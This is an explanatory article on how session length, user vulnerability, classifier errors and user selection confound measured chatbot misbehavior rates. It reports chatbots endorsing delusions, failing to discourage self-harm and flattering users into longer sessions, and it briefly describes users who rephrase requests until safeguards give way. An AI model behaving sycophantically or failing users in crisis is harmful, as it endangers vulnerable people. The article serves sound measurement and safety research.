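# Confounding between session length, user vulnerability and chatbot misbehavior rates

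## Why misbehavior looks more common in long conversations

Chatbots based on large language models, such as ChatGPT, sometimes break standards stated by their developers or outside evaluators, for instance by endorsing a user's delusion or failing to discourage self-harm. Such misbehavior appears to be more frequent in long conversations than in short ones, among heavy users, and on accounts where the chatbot remembers earlier conversations. But nobody assigns people to these conditions. Someone in acute distress, or someone trying to extract a forbidden answer, may choose to talk far longer than someone who wants a recipe. This is a case of confounding, in which two things rise and fall together partly because a third influences both.

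A turn is one user message and the chatbot's reply to it. A session is one continuous conversation, and its length is the number of turns.

OpenAI acknowledged the pattern in August 2025, after several cases of people using ChatGPT during acute crises. In *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), OpenAI wrote that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions". According to the post, ChatGPT may correctly point to a hotline when a user first mentions suicidal intent but, many messages later, might give an answer that violates the safeguards. OpenAI explained that parts of the model's safety training may degrade as the exchange grows.

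The example does not establish the diagnosis, which may still be right. A person who is still writing about suicide after several hours is probably sending a different kind of message than at the start, and is probably not a typical user. The post gives no failure rates for short and long sessions, either overall or for similar people.

In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) analyzed 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbot use. Declarations of romantic interest, and messages in which the chatbot described itself as sentient, were much more common in longer conversations. The researchers wrote that these topics "could promote or result from user over-engagement", and added that safeguards may weaken over many turns. The logs are consistent with all of these explanations.

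### Four explanations

The plainest explanation is that a longer session contains more replies, and any of them can go wrong. *Time-To-Inconsistency* (2025), a study of how soon models abandon a correct answer under pressure from a user, sets out the arithmetic. Let *h*ᵤ be the per-turn risk, meaning the probability of a failure at turn *u* in a session that has reached that turn without one. The probability of getting through *t* turns with no failure is then

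(1 − *h*₁) × (1 − *h*₂) × … × (1 − *h*ₜ).

If every turn carries the same one-in-a-thousand risk of failure, about 1% of ten-turn sessions and about 18% of two-hundred-turn sessions will contain at least one failure, even though the model is as safe at turn 200 as at turn 1.

The same arithmetic applies to developers' claims of improvement. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* reports a later OpenAI figure of more than 95% reliability in longer, more challenging conversations. That figure needs no adjustment if it is the share of whole conversations that meet the standard. But if 95% of individual replies meet it, and failures are independent, only about 36% of twenty-turn conversations will have no failures.

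User selection can explain a rise in the average per-turn risk, which having more chances to fail cannot. Suppose that 90 of every 100 sessions come from users whose messages carry a per-turn risk of 0.1%, and the other 10 come from people in distress whose messages carry a risk of 1%. The average risk at the first turn is 0.19%. If 5% of the ordinary sessions and 50% of the distressed ones reach turn 100, the remaining sessions are split almost evenly between the two groups, and their average per-turn risk is 0.57%, three times the starting figure. These numbers are invented, but they show that the average risk can rise steeply even if neither the model nor any single user changes. Adversarial users may have long sessions for a different reason. Someone who rephrases a forbidden request until the chatbot complies has a long session because it kept refusing, and may leave as soon as it complies.

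Misbehavior can also lengthen the session in which it occurs. A user who is told that his theory will change physics has a reason to keep talking, and so does one whose chatbot professes love. This can happen even if nobody designed the chatbot to prolong sessions. OpenAI stated in its August post that its goal isn't to hold people's attention and that ChatGPT encourages breaks during very long sessions, but a flattering reply can still keep someone talking. In theory, the user doesn't have to be vulnerable either. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) models a user who revises beliefs exactly as probability theory prescribes while talking to a sycophantic chatbot, one that leans toward agreement. The simulated user can spiral into a false belief even when the chatbot presents only true facts, provided it selects the ones that confirm what the user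 already suspects. Because the simulated user is idealized, this result shows that a spiral doesn't require vulnerability, but leaves open how much vulnerability contributes to real spirals.

The remaining explanation, offered by OpenAI, is that accumulated context changes the model's behavior. A language model generates each reply from the preceding text of the session, so the same question can get a different answer at turn 150 than at turn 5. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) describes an experiment by Li and colleagues (2024) in which Meta's LLaMA-2-70B conversed with itself and drifted significantly from its specified persona within eight rounds. User selection cannot explain this drift because no human users were involved, but drifting from a persona is not in itself misbehavior. More direct evidence comes from *DelusionEval*, in which Moore, Mock and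 colleagues (2026) replayed real conversations and found that several delusion-linked behaviors became more common when more of the earlier history was attached.

Context can also raise the failure rate by changing which replies are safe. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) points out that a request may look ordinary on its own but mean something very different after earlier signs of distress. For example, if a user disclosed a wish to die at turn 40, the same factual answer about medication doses might be acceptable at turn 3 and a serious failure at turn 80. In that case the task has become harder, but the model's behavior hasn't changed.

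All four processes can operate in the same session and reinforce one another. For example, a distressed person may stay longer, so the conversation history fills with agreement. The chatbot then becomes more likely to agree in its next reply, which can keep the person in the conversation even longer.

### The causal diagram

Epidemiologists sort out such tangles with a causal diagram, in which each variable is a point and an arrow runs from a cause to its effect. For long chatbot sessions the main arrows are these:

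- vulnerability → session length (people in distress keep talking)
- vulnerability → misbehavior (their messages are harder to answer safely)
- misbehavior → later session length (some bad replies hold the user's interest)
- accumulated context → misbehavior (the history shifts the next reply)

Length also affects context, since every turn adds text. Vulnerability here covers both a user's current state, such as acute distress, and a history of psychosis or similar illness. For adversarial users, the intention to break the safeguards replaces vulnerability in the diagram.

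If a causal diagram ignores time, the arrows between session length and misbehavior form a loop, which standard causal diagrams do not allow. Bashir, Kebschull and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Inference in Clinical Research*, note that distinguishing feedback from its alternatives requires careful attention to the order of events. Splitting the variables by turn removes the loop. Misbehavior at turn 10 influences whether the session reaches turn 50, and the text accumulated by turn 50 influences the reply at turn 51. This order cannot be recovered from a dataset that records only each session's total length and total number of bad replies.

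Some experimental evidence supports a causal link from user vulnerability to chatbot misbehavior. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) identifies a direction in a model's internal activations that separates its default assistant persona from other characters, and tracks where replies fall along it. Other AI models played the users in 100 conversations per topic, each up to 15 turns long. Three open models stayed near the assistant end during coding and writing help, but drifted away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical talk about AI. Replies tended to fall far from the assistant end after certain kinds of user message, including vulnerable emotional disclosures. In a separate test, positions farther from that end went with more harmful answers to harmful questions (correlations of 0.39 to 0.52).

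The latest user message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell, but only about 10% of the variation in how far it moved from the previous reply. This suggests that the model's state depends mostly on what the user has just written. In a set of long, emotional sessions, the model could therefore appear to get worse with length when the difference is actually due to the messages. However, the conversations were simulated and short, and each user message depended on what had come before, so the experiment does not rule out a slower effect over hundreds of turns.

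### Confounders, mediators and colliders

A confounder influences both the exposure (here, session length) and the outcome (here, misbehavior). Bashir and colleagues illustrate it with a study in which people who own more bookshelves have less gum disease. Higher income and education lead to both more books and better dental care, while the shelves have no effect on gum disease. Similarly, a suicidal crisis may keep someone typing to a chatbot until dawn and also make every message harder to answer safely. Hernán and Robins (2020), in *Causal Inference*, stress that an association of this kind is real. It can be used to predict who will have trouble, but not what would happen if someone shortened the session.

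A mediator lies on the causal path from the exposure to the outcome. If extra turns fill the history with flattering replies, and this flattery makes the model more likely to endorse a delusion, the accumulated flattery is a mediator. An analyst who treats it as a confounder and compares only long and short sessions with equal amounts of prior flattery removes part of the effect of length they are trying to measure.

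A collider is a common effect of two variables, and selecting cases on it can create an association between its causes. Suppose either extreme use or a psychiatric crisis is enough to bring a chat log to a journalist's attention. Among the logs journalists hold, users without a crisis will then mostly be extreme users, even if crisis and extreme use are unrelated in the population. In *Characterizing the spiral*, a review of delusions associated with AI, Augustin, Pollak and Morrin (2026) observe that reported cases are the ones severe enough to reach clinics or the media, and that nobody knows how many intensive users are unaffected.

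Under reverse causation, misbehavior makes conversations longer. For example, a chatbot might tell a user at turn 12 that he has made a historic discovery, which leads him to continue for another 300 turns. Anyone who looked only at the finished session might conclude that its length had caused the misbehavior.

Effect modification means that the size of an effect differs between kinds of users. For example, a model's replies might change a great deal over two hundred turns about being under surveillance but hardly at all over two hundred turns of debugging. Augustin and colleagues draw on a related distinction between a chatbot as "amplifier", which worsens an existing illness, and as "catalyst", which sets off new symptoms in someone previously healthy. The two routes probably involve different user vulnerabilities, so there is little reason to expect length to matter equally in both.

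Hernán and Robins show that whether an effect differs between groups also depends on the scale of measurement. If long sessions raise the risk of a harmful reply from 1% to 2% for ordinary users and from 10% to 11% for vulnerable ones, the added risk is one percentage point in both groups, but the relative increase is 100% for ordinary users and only 10% for vulnerable ones. A single figure for "the effect of long sessions" therefore means little without a description of the users. A model tendency, the rate at which a given model misbehaves, should likewise be reported with the mix of users and conversation histories it applies to.

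Random assignment would remove the confounding. A company could flip a coin for each new session to decide whether to end it after 20 turns or let it run to 200. Because the flip doesn't depend on the user's state of mind, the two groups would have about equal shares of distressed and adversarial users, and of users with traits that nobody has thought to measure. Misbehavior couldn't affect the assignment either, so any difference in outcomes beyond chance would be an effect of the limit.

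The experiment would leave other problems unsolved. The group with the higher limit would still have more turns in which something could go wrong, so a higher count per session could reflect more turns, a higher risk per turn, or both. Users in that group would also still choose when to stop. Comparing their turn 150 with their turn 10 would reintroduce selection, because only some of them reach turn 150. Hernán and Robins make the general point that randomization protects against confounding but not against selection that happens afterwards.

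### What depends on the answer

The right fix for misbehavior in long conversations depends on its cause. If long histories degrade the replies, a developer can train the model on long histories or limit session length, as Microsoft did with its Bing chatbot in 2023. If people in crisis make up a larger share of users in longer sessions, a limit may do little for them, since they can open a new session and send the same message. Recognizing distress early and bringing in other people would probably help more. In its August 2025 post, OpenAI proposed both kinds of fix, including stronger safeguards in long conversations and easier access to emergency services and therapists.

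Some evidence suggests that the model itself causes part of the problem and that this part can be reduced. In May 2026 OpenAI reported that new safety updates had improved safe responses in long single-conversation tests by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. OpenAI wrote the test scenarios to emulate high-risk situations, so user self-selection could not affect the results. However, the company did not give starting rates and chose the scenarios for their difficulty, so the figures do not show how much of the excess misbehavior in ordinary long sessions comes from the model.

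Courts and regulators already face the question of blame. Moore, Anthis and colleagues mention seven lawsuits against OpenAI in November 2025, with allegations that included dependency, delusions and suicide, and a December letter in which 42 US state attorneys general demanded safeguards from chatbot developers. Augustin and colleagues, however, conclude that no reported case has established that interacting with AI causes people to develop delusions.

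Attributing misbehavior to the wrong cause can make a chatbot look worse or better than it is. A chatbot that attracts lonely or distressed people will show a higher raw rate of misbehavior than one that programmers use for debugging, even if the two would give identical replies to identical messages, so ranking them by raw rates would be unfair to the first. A developer could also point to the troubled users in its long sessions to dismiss a real decline in its safeguards. Even when user selection explains the whole rise in misbehavior, it does not fully excuse the model. In the invented example above, selection accounts for the whole rise from 0.19% to 0.57%, but the model still fails distressed users ten times as often as everyone else, from the first turn onward.

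## Counting misbehavior per message, per session and per user

To compare long and short sessions, an analyst needs a misbehavior rate, which can be the number of failures per message, per session or per user. For the same conversations, these rates may differ more than a hundredfold. Epidemiologists face the same problem when they count illness among people they have followed for different lengths of time, and most of their solutions also apply to chatbots.

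### Risks and rates

Cumulative incidence is the proportion of a group that has at least one event within a stated period. For chatbots, the group can be a set of sessions and the period a number of turns. If the per-turn risk has a constant value *h*, the cumulative incidence over *n* turns is

1 − (1 − *h*)ⁿ,

which follows from the earlier formula and, at *h* = 0.1%, gives the same 1% for 10-turn sessions and 18% for 200-turn sessions.

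A cumulative incidence means little unless the period it covers is stated. *Measuring Disease Occurrence and Causal Effects* (Rothman, 2002) gives the example of a newspaper reporting that 60-year-old women have a 2% risk of dying from cardiovascular disease. That figure would be far too high for the next week and too low for the rest of their lives. A report that 2% of sessions contain a harmful reply is similarly hard to interpret unless it gives the length of the sessions.

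The incidence rate instead divides the number of events by the total time at risk. Epidemiologists measure this time in person-time, so someone they follow for five years adds five person-years to the denominator. For chatbots, the natural unit is the turn. At *h* = 0.1%, a thousand 10-turn sessions contain about 10 failures in 10,000 turns, and a thousand 200-turn sessions contain about 200 failures in 200,000 turns. Both rates are one per thousand turns. Dividing by turns therefore removes the effect of having more chances to fail, but not the effects of user selection or accumulated context.

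An incidence rate is an average over many turns, while a per-turn risk is the risk at one particular turn. If a model's risk is 0.05% at each turn up to turn 100 and 0.15% at each turn after that, its incidence rate over 200-turn sessions is about 0.1% per turn, and only the per-turn risks show the increase.

Rothman's rule is that the denominator should include all the time in which an event would have counted, and no other time. An analyst who counts only the first failure in each session must therefore leave out the turns after that failure. Dividing first failures by all turns makes long sessions look safer than they are. If the risk is 1% per turn, this calculation would give a rate of only 0.43% in 200-turn sessions.

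Many sessions end without a failure, and nobody knows whether one would have occurred had they continued. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) handles this with a standard method. It follows AI agents for up to 20 steps and records when each one first makes a claim that ends its run. An agent that never makes such a claim counts as having lasted 20 steps, with its later behavior unknown. A regression estimates the risk at each step among the agents still running. If the method were applied to chat logs, a session that stopped at turn 12 would contribute 12 turns of data.

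Estimating per-turn risk this way works if the sessions that stop would have had the same later risk as similar sessions that continue. That assumption was safe in the agent experiment because a fixed limit ended the remaining runs. In chat logs, users decide when to stop, so a per-turn risk that rises with session length may still reflect which users stayed, not an effect of length.

### Users and messages in OpenAI's figures

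OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated how often ChatGPT users show signs of serious trouble, and the estimates depend heavily on the choice of denominator.

| Sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |
| Suicidal thoughts or plans | 0.15% (explicit signs of planning or intent) | 0.05% (explicit or implicit signs of ideation or intent) |

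These figures all describe users, not chatbot misbehavior. They would be the same whether ChatGPT had answered these messages well or badly.

The share of users who show signs of psychosis or mania is seven times the share of messages that do, and for emotional attachment it is five times. The share of users is higher because one message is enough to count someone for the week, while most of their other messages may show no sign. If the average user sent 35 messages a week (an invented figure), users with signs of psychosis or mania would send an average of five messages showing them, and emotionally attached users seven. But OpenAI rounded the share of messages for psychosis or mania to 0.01%, and the true ratio could be anywhere from about 4 to 15, so the data don't show which kind of sign recurs more often in the same person.

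The two suicide figures cannot be compared even this roughly, because the figure for messages includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts without a plan, which the figure for users leaves out.

The weekly shares also measure prevalence rather than incidence. A University of North Carolina teaching handout (UNC, 2023) defines prevalence as the proportion of people who have a condition at a given point or during a given period, whether or not it is new. Someone whose mania lasts three weeks can appear in three weekly counts. A rise in the weekly share could mean that more people are becoming ill, that they stay ill longer, or that people who are ill have started using ChatGPT more.

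Small percentages can still mean many people. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* applied these percentages to 800 million weekly users and estimated that 560,000 people show signs of psychosis or mania and 1.2 million show signs of suicidal planning. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (September 2026) put weekly users at more than a billion. If the percentages have not changed, the totals are now above 700,000 and 1.5 million. Such totals help in planning crisis services, but they grow with the user base even if the risk to each user stays the same.

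OpenAI reported on ChatGPT's replies mostly in relative terms. It estimated that an update had cut the rate of undesired replies in difficult mental health conversations by 65% in real traffic. The absolute figures come from tests, in which 92% of the new model's replies met OpenAI's standard, compared with 27% of its predecessor's. OpenAI selected the test cases for their difficulty and warns in its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* that the error rates do not represent average traffic.

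In August 2026 Transluce, an organization that evaluates AI models, reported that the newest models reinforced delusions or mania in about 2% to 36% of conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69% to 82% for several older ones. Transluce measured these rates in conversations with simulated users in crisis, many of them designed as difficult cases. The rates are useful for comparing models, but they are not estimates of how often ordinary conversations go wrong.

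### Exposure-conditional incidence

A more informative rate divides misbehavior by the opportunities for it. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) define exposure as "the opportunity for harm to occur". They estimate that US users had about 4 million chatbot conversations seeking support for suicidal thoughts or self-harm in 2024, and about 12 million in 2025. The number in which the chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it rose from 2.4 million to 4 million, but the rate per conversation fell from 60% to 33%.

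Those levels are probably much too high, because the researchers took their failure rates from OpenAI's tests on deliberately difficult conversations and assumed that other companies' chatbots performed the same. The decline is more credible, since the same bias affects both years. Even so, their uncertainty calculation gave only a 59% probability that exposure had risen while harm per exposure fell.

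To study session length, an analyst needs the exposure-conditional incidence, which is the number of misbehavior events divided by the amount of a specified exposure. The analyst must first define the event, such as a reply that fails to discourage self-harm. The definition should include how much of the conversation the rater reads. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) studied real conversations in four countries and found that about one in five was high-risk when raters judged the replies in isolation. Of those that looked safe, about one in four was unsafe for the person asking. In Moore and colleagues' study of delusional spirals, the language model that labeled each message was given only the three previous messages as context. A labeler with so little context can miss a reply that is dangerous because of something the user disclosed fifty messages earlier, and such misses are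 probably more common late in a session.

The rate also depends on which turns are counted. A chatbot can claim to be sentient at any turn, but it can fail to discourage self-harm only once the subject has come up. Moore and colleagues found that chatbots encouraged or facilitated self-harm after 9.9% of disclosures of suicidal thoughts. Per message, that rate would be a tiny fraction of a percent, because only 69 of the 391,562 messages contained such a disclosure.

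The analyst divides turns into exposure bands by their position in the session, such as turns 1 to 50 and all later turns. A 200-turn session therefore adds 50 turns to the early band and 150 to the late one. Sorting whole sessions by their final length would be a mistake, because misbehavior can prolong a session, and early failures would then raise the misbehavior rate for long sessions.

Finally, the analyst groups users into strata of similar vulnerability. This grouping should use information from before the session, because distress that appears at turn 80 may result from the chatbot's earlier replies. The rate in each cell is the number of events divided by the number of eligible turns. In this invented example, an event is a failure to discourage self-harm, and the eligible turns are replies to suicidal messages.

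| Turns | Users | Eligible turns | Failures | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–50 | Earlier crisis on record | 2,000 | 80 | 4% |
| 1–50 | No earlier crisis on record | 8,000 | 80 | 1% |
| After 50 | Earlier crisis on record | 8,000 | 400 | 5% |
| After 50 | No earlier crisis on record | 2,000 | 20 | 1% |

Suppose the logs contain 9 million turns in the early band and 1 million in the late band, on all subjects. Failures are then about 24 times as common per turn in the late band, but only 2.6 times as common per eligible turn (4.2% against 1.6%). The two ratios differ because suicidal messages make up a larger share of late turns. Within the strata, the rate per eligible turn rises by a quarter for users with an earlier crisis and does not rise for the others. Session length may not cause even that increase, since users with an earlier crisis who talk past turn 50 may be in a worse state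 than those who stop sooner.

*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) also presents separate turn-by-turn curves for simulated users of different vulnerability. Concerning behavior increased with turn number on average, but this does not mean that a typical conversation deteriorated, because the conversations followed four different patterns. Some barely escalated, some worsened gradually, some went wrong soon after the first turn and stayed that way, and some got worse and then recovered.

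### Repeated failures with the same users

An incidence rate gives a thousand turns from one person the same weight as one turn from each of a thousand people, so a few heavy users can determine the result in chat logs. One of the 19 participants in Moore and colleagues' study accounted for 121,415 of the messages, or 31%, and the three most active accounted for 57%, so a per-message rate over the whole dataset would mostly describe those three people. The researchers also reported averages across participants, which weight everyone equally.

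Clustering also makes a rate less certain than it looks. Suppose 1,000 users each receive 100 replies, and 40 of the 100,000 replies are failures. If the failures are independent, the 95% confidence interval for the 0.04% rate runs from about 0.03% to 0.05%. But if four users received ten failures each, another sample of 1,000 users could easily have included one such user or eight, so the interval should run from about 0.01% to 0.08%.

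Analysts can obtain the wider interval by resampling users instead of messages. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of AI-written reviews of scientific papers, resampled papers to allow for similarities among reviews of the same paper. The researchers drew 82 papers at random from the original 82, allowing repeats, and recalculated the result from all the data for those papers. They did this 10,000 times and used the spread of the results as the interval. In a chatbot study, the user takes the place of the paper. Resampling sessions would not be enough, because one person in crisis may open dozens of them.

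Moore and colleagues accounted for clustering by participant when they estimated how particular messages relate to the remaining length of a conversation. But with only 19 participants, such corrections tend to leave the intervals too narrow.

Counting every failure, not only the first, raises a further problem. *On reporting results from randomized controlled trials with recurrent events* describes a model that keeps people in the denominator after an event but assumes that the numbers of events in separate periods are independent. That assumption is doubtful for chatbots, because if a chatbot endorses a delusion at turn 30, the endorsement stays in the conversation history and may make another one more likely at turn 31.

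### False positives and false trends

Nobody can read millions of messages, so researchers usually have a classifier, often another language model, label them. When events are rare, even an accurate classifier can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose 100 of a million messages show real signs of psychosis or mania, the proportion OpenAI estimated. A classifier that catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest will produce 90 correct flags and about 1,000 false ones. The measured rate is then 0.11%, eleven times the true one.

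OpenAI acknowledged this problem in a footnote, comparing it to testing for a rare disease, but did not publish its system's error rates. Its message figures could therefore be far off even if its classifier is good.

The general formula appears in Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, which describes how the image-sharing platform Pinterest measures harmful content:

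measured rate = *r* × true rate + *f* × (1 − true rate).

Here *r* is the share of real events the classifier catches, and *f* is the share of harmless items it flags. For rare events, *f* matters most. Missing a tenth of the real events lowers the measured rate by only a tenth, but even a small *f* can make the measured rate several times the true rate.

Real classifiers often do worse than the one in the example. *AICompanionBench* (2026) tested 20 language models as judges of conversations with AI companions. Depending on the model, they wrongly flagged between 3% and 90% of the harmless conversations. When Moore and colleagues checked their classifier on 280 randomly chosen messages, human reviewers agreed with only 19 of its 49 flags. Two of the researchers also reviewed every message flagged for suicidal or violent thoughts, because these subjects are so sensitive. They confirmed 69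 of the 81 flags for suicidal thoughts and 82 of the 133 for violent thoughts.

False positives can also make heavy users look vulnerable. If a classifier wrongly flags 0.01% of messages, someone who sends ten messages has a 0.1% chance of at least one false flag, while someone who sends a thousand has a chance of almost 10%. An analyst who counts anyone with a flagged message as vulnerable would find a higher rate of vulnerability among heavy users even if vulnerability and usage were unrelated.

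If *r* and *f* are known, rearranging the formula gives the true rate:

true rate = (measured rate − *f*) / (*r* − *f*).

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, published in 1978. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that it becomes unstable when *r* and *f* are close, as they are for a weak classifier. Even with a good classifier, the corrected rate can be uncertain when the event is rare. If a check of 1,000 harmless messages turns up one false flag, the best estimate of *f* is 0.1%, but values from almost zero to 0.56% are plausible. In the psychosis example, the corrected rate could then lie anywhere from zero to about 0.12%.

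The correction is also useless if the classifier flags nothing, as happened with one set of conversations in *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of AI agents handling customer transactions. A measured rate of zero can mean either that there were no failures or that the classifier missed them all.

Classifier errors affect short and long sessions unequally if the error rate changes with session length, and *ObjexMT* (2025) found that the accuracy of language-model judges varied with the length of the transcript. Suppose the true failure rate is 0.1% per reply throughout, and the classifier always catches 90% of failures but wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless replies early in a session and 0.5% of them later. The measured rate then rises from 0.19% to 0.59%, nearly the same increase that user selection produced in the earlier example, though neither the chatbot nor the mix of users has changed.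 Classifier errors can also hide a real deterioration, for example if the true rate doubles while the share of failures that the classifier catches falls by half.

To rule this out, researchers need to measure the classifier's errors separately for each band of turns and each group of users. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) did a similar check for memory, comparing its judge with human labels on replies written with and without stored memories. On replies written with memories, the judge produced 112 false positives and missed only two violations, so the reported violation rates are upper bounds.

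Such checks take a lot of work, because most randomly chosen replies are harmless and few come from very long sessions. Pinterest reduces the work by sampling risky and widely viewed items more often, then weighting each item inversely to its chance of selection so that the estimate still represents the whole platform. Chatbot researchers could also sample late turns and likely failures more heavily, as long as every turn has some chance of selection, even turns the classifier labels harmless.

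## Who ends up in long sessions and in the logs researchers see

User selection can make the measured per-turn risk rise with session length, even with perfect labels and the right denominator. The earlier example compared only turn 1 with turn 100. If we give each kind of user a probability of continuing after every turn, we can see how quickly the mix of users can change and where the effect stops.

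### Two groups that leave at different speeds

In an invented example, 1,000 sessions begin. In 950 of them, the chatbot has a 0.01% chance of failing on each turn, and the user has a 90% chance of continuing after each turn. In the other 50, the user is in distress, the chance of failure is 0.5%, and the chance of continuing is 98%. The risk per turn stays the same however long a session lasts, and a failure doesn't affect whether the user continues. Ordinary sessions then last 10 turns on average, and those with distressed users last 50.

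After *k* continuations, 950 × 0.90ᵏ ordinary sessions and 50 × 0.98ᵏ distressed ones remain. The pooled risk is the average over all of them:

(950 × 0.90ᵏ × 0.01% + 50 × 0.98ᵏ × 0.5%) / (950 × 0.90ᵏ + 50 × 0.98ᵏ).

| Continuations | Ordinary sessions left | Distressed sessions left | Distressed share | Pooled per-turn risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 950 | 50 | 5% | 0.035% |
| 10 | 331 | 41 | 11% | 0.064% |
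| 20 | 115 | 33 | 22% | 0.12% |
| 30 | 40 | 27 | 40% | 0.21% |
| 50 | 5 | 18 | 79% | 0.40% |
| 100 | almost none | 7 | over 99% | 0.50% |

After 50 continuations, the pooled risk is more than eleven times its starting value, though no individual session has become riskier. Each turn multiplies the ratio of distressed to ordinary sessions by 0.98/0.90, or about 1.09, so the ratio doubles roughly every eight turns. If both groups were equally likely to continue, the pooled risk would stay at 0.035%, however much their risks differed.

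The rise levels off at 0.5% because an average cannot exceed the risk of the most at-risk group. If the measured risk kept climbing after nearly all the remaining users were distressed, something else, such as accumulated context, would have to explain it. This test is hard to use in practice because real users differ by degrees, and a few very persistent people with a very high risk could keep the average rising for hundreds of turns.

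A limit on session length could also look more effective than it is. In this example, a cap of 50 turns would remove about 8% of all turns but a third of all failures, provided nobody opened a new session. The company could truthfully report a large improvement even though each remaining reply would be as risky as before.

Interviews suggest why distressed people might keep talking to chatbots longer. In *Engagement-Optimized Care*, Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026) followed 18 people in the United States who used general-purpose chatbots for emotional support. Some had given up therapy because of its cost, some faced waits of months, and some did not want to burden their friends. For most of them, the chatbot filled gaps that other people left, such as the hours when a therapist was unavailable. The interviews make it plausible that distressed people have longer sessions, but they do not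 test this, because the researchers recruited only people who already used chatbots this way at least once a week and did not compare session lengths.

Most of these participants had begun with practical tasks, such as work or school assignments, and drifted toward personal matters, often without noticing. Real users can therefore move from one group to the other. If someone starts a session by asking for help with an email and is describing a breakdown by turn 40, the risk rises even though the model is the same. An analyst who classified the user by the opening message would attribute the added risk to session length.

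### Users who stop when the model fails

When an adversarial user keeps trying until the model complies and then leaves, the failure occurs on the last turn. Because of this stopping rule, the session's length mainly measures how many turns it took to get the model to comply.

If each attempt has a 5% chance of success and users continue until one succeeds, these sessions last 20 turns on average. At 1%, they last 100. The risk is the same at every attempt, but every failure appears at the end of a conversation, often a long one, so someone reading the logs might conclude that the safeguards weakened over time. A reader who took long sessions as a sign of weakness would also rank two models in the wrong order, because the more resistant model has longer sessions.

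Dividing each session's failures by its turns produces the opposite mistake. A session that ends when the user's fifth attempt makes the model fail has a failure rate of 20%, and one that ends at the fiftieth attempt has a rate of 2%, so the model seems safer in longer sessions. The per-turn risk avoids both errors, and in this example it would be 5% at every turn.

The per-turn risk stays flat only if the users are equally skilled. Suppose half of them succeed with probability 10% per attempt and the other half with probability 1%. The risk starts at 5.5% per turn, but among those still trying after 20 refusals it is about 2.2%, because most of the skilled users have already got what they wanted. This selection lowers the measured risk and could hide a real weakening of the safeguards. Distressed users who stay push the measured risk up, so in logs that contain both them and users trying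 to get past the safeguards, the curve may be flat because two large biases offset each other.

Persistent users may also learn from each refusal and improve their requests, so that later attempts succeed more often. The final message might have worked just as well at turn 1.

### Vulnerability and misbehavior in Claude conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) measured how often vulnerability and misbehavior occur together in ordinary traffic. The researchers, from Anthropic (the developer of the chatbot Claude) and two other institutions, analyzed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. They looked for "disempowerment potential", the potential for a conversation to distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions.

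A small language model first filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and those in which the user showed malicious intent. A larger model then rated the rest on several scales as none, mild, moderate or severe. A severe rating for reality distortion means that the chatbot confirmed delusional beliefs or supplied fabricated information. A severe rating for vulnerability means that the user's capacity was severely compromised, for instance in an acute crisis.

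Severe reality distortion potential appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1,100 of the 1.5 million. Severe vulnerability appeared in about one in 300, or 5,000. The share of conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose with each level of vulnerability. Among those conversations, signs of actual harm also became more common as vulnerability increased. These signs included users acting on a false belief or regretting a message Claude had written for them.

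This gradient suggests that vulnerable people receive worse replies, but the evidence is weaker than it looks because both ratings come from the same transcript, and a longer transcript offers more opportunities for both vulnerability and misbehavior to appear. Suppose that 90% of conversations last 10 turns and 10% last 100. At every turn there is a 0.1% chance that the user reveals a crisis and, independently, a 0.1% chance that the chatbot misbehaves. Misbehavior then occurs in about 5.4% of the conversations where the user reveals a crisis and 1.8% of the others, a threefold difference due entirely to length.

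The scales also overlap. A chatbot can confirm a delusion only if the user has expressed one, and a rater who sees the delusion may well mark the user as vulnerable. The scales for value judgments and actions depend heavily on what the user does. "Severe" action distortion, for example, means the user hands many decisions to the chatbot. Because the gradient combines all three scales, part of it is a correlation between two features of the users. The ratings also don't show whether the user was vulnerable before the chatbot misbehaved.

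Over 95% of the ratings were within one level of a human rater's. That is a loose standard on a four-level scale, since a rater that always answered "mild" would meet it in every case except a severe one. The initial filter kept almost 90% of the conversations with moderate or severe signs.

Sharma and colleagues examined each conversation in isolation, so their figure of one severely vulnerable conversation in 300 is not a rate per user. The filter removed malicious users, so the results provide no evidence about adversarial selection.

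The published rates are not broken down by session length, but summaries of similar conversations give some indication of how long sessions run. Those about severe vulnerability describe conversations of 30 to over 200 exchanges, or 15 to over 300, and one about chatbots confirming persecution stories describes 30 to over 50. These figures are consistent with people in crisis having long sessions, but it is unclear how unusual these lengths are without the same figures for ordinary conversations.

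In most groups of conversations with reality distortion potential, the distortion grew as the conversation went on. Some users leaving sooner than others cannot explain a change within a single conversation. But the researchers were describing conversations already rated moderate or severe. Many of these will have started innocently, so they must have escalated to receive that rating. In the most common pattern, users also sought validation and built on it, so their own messages were changing too.

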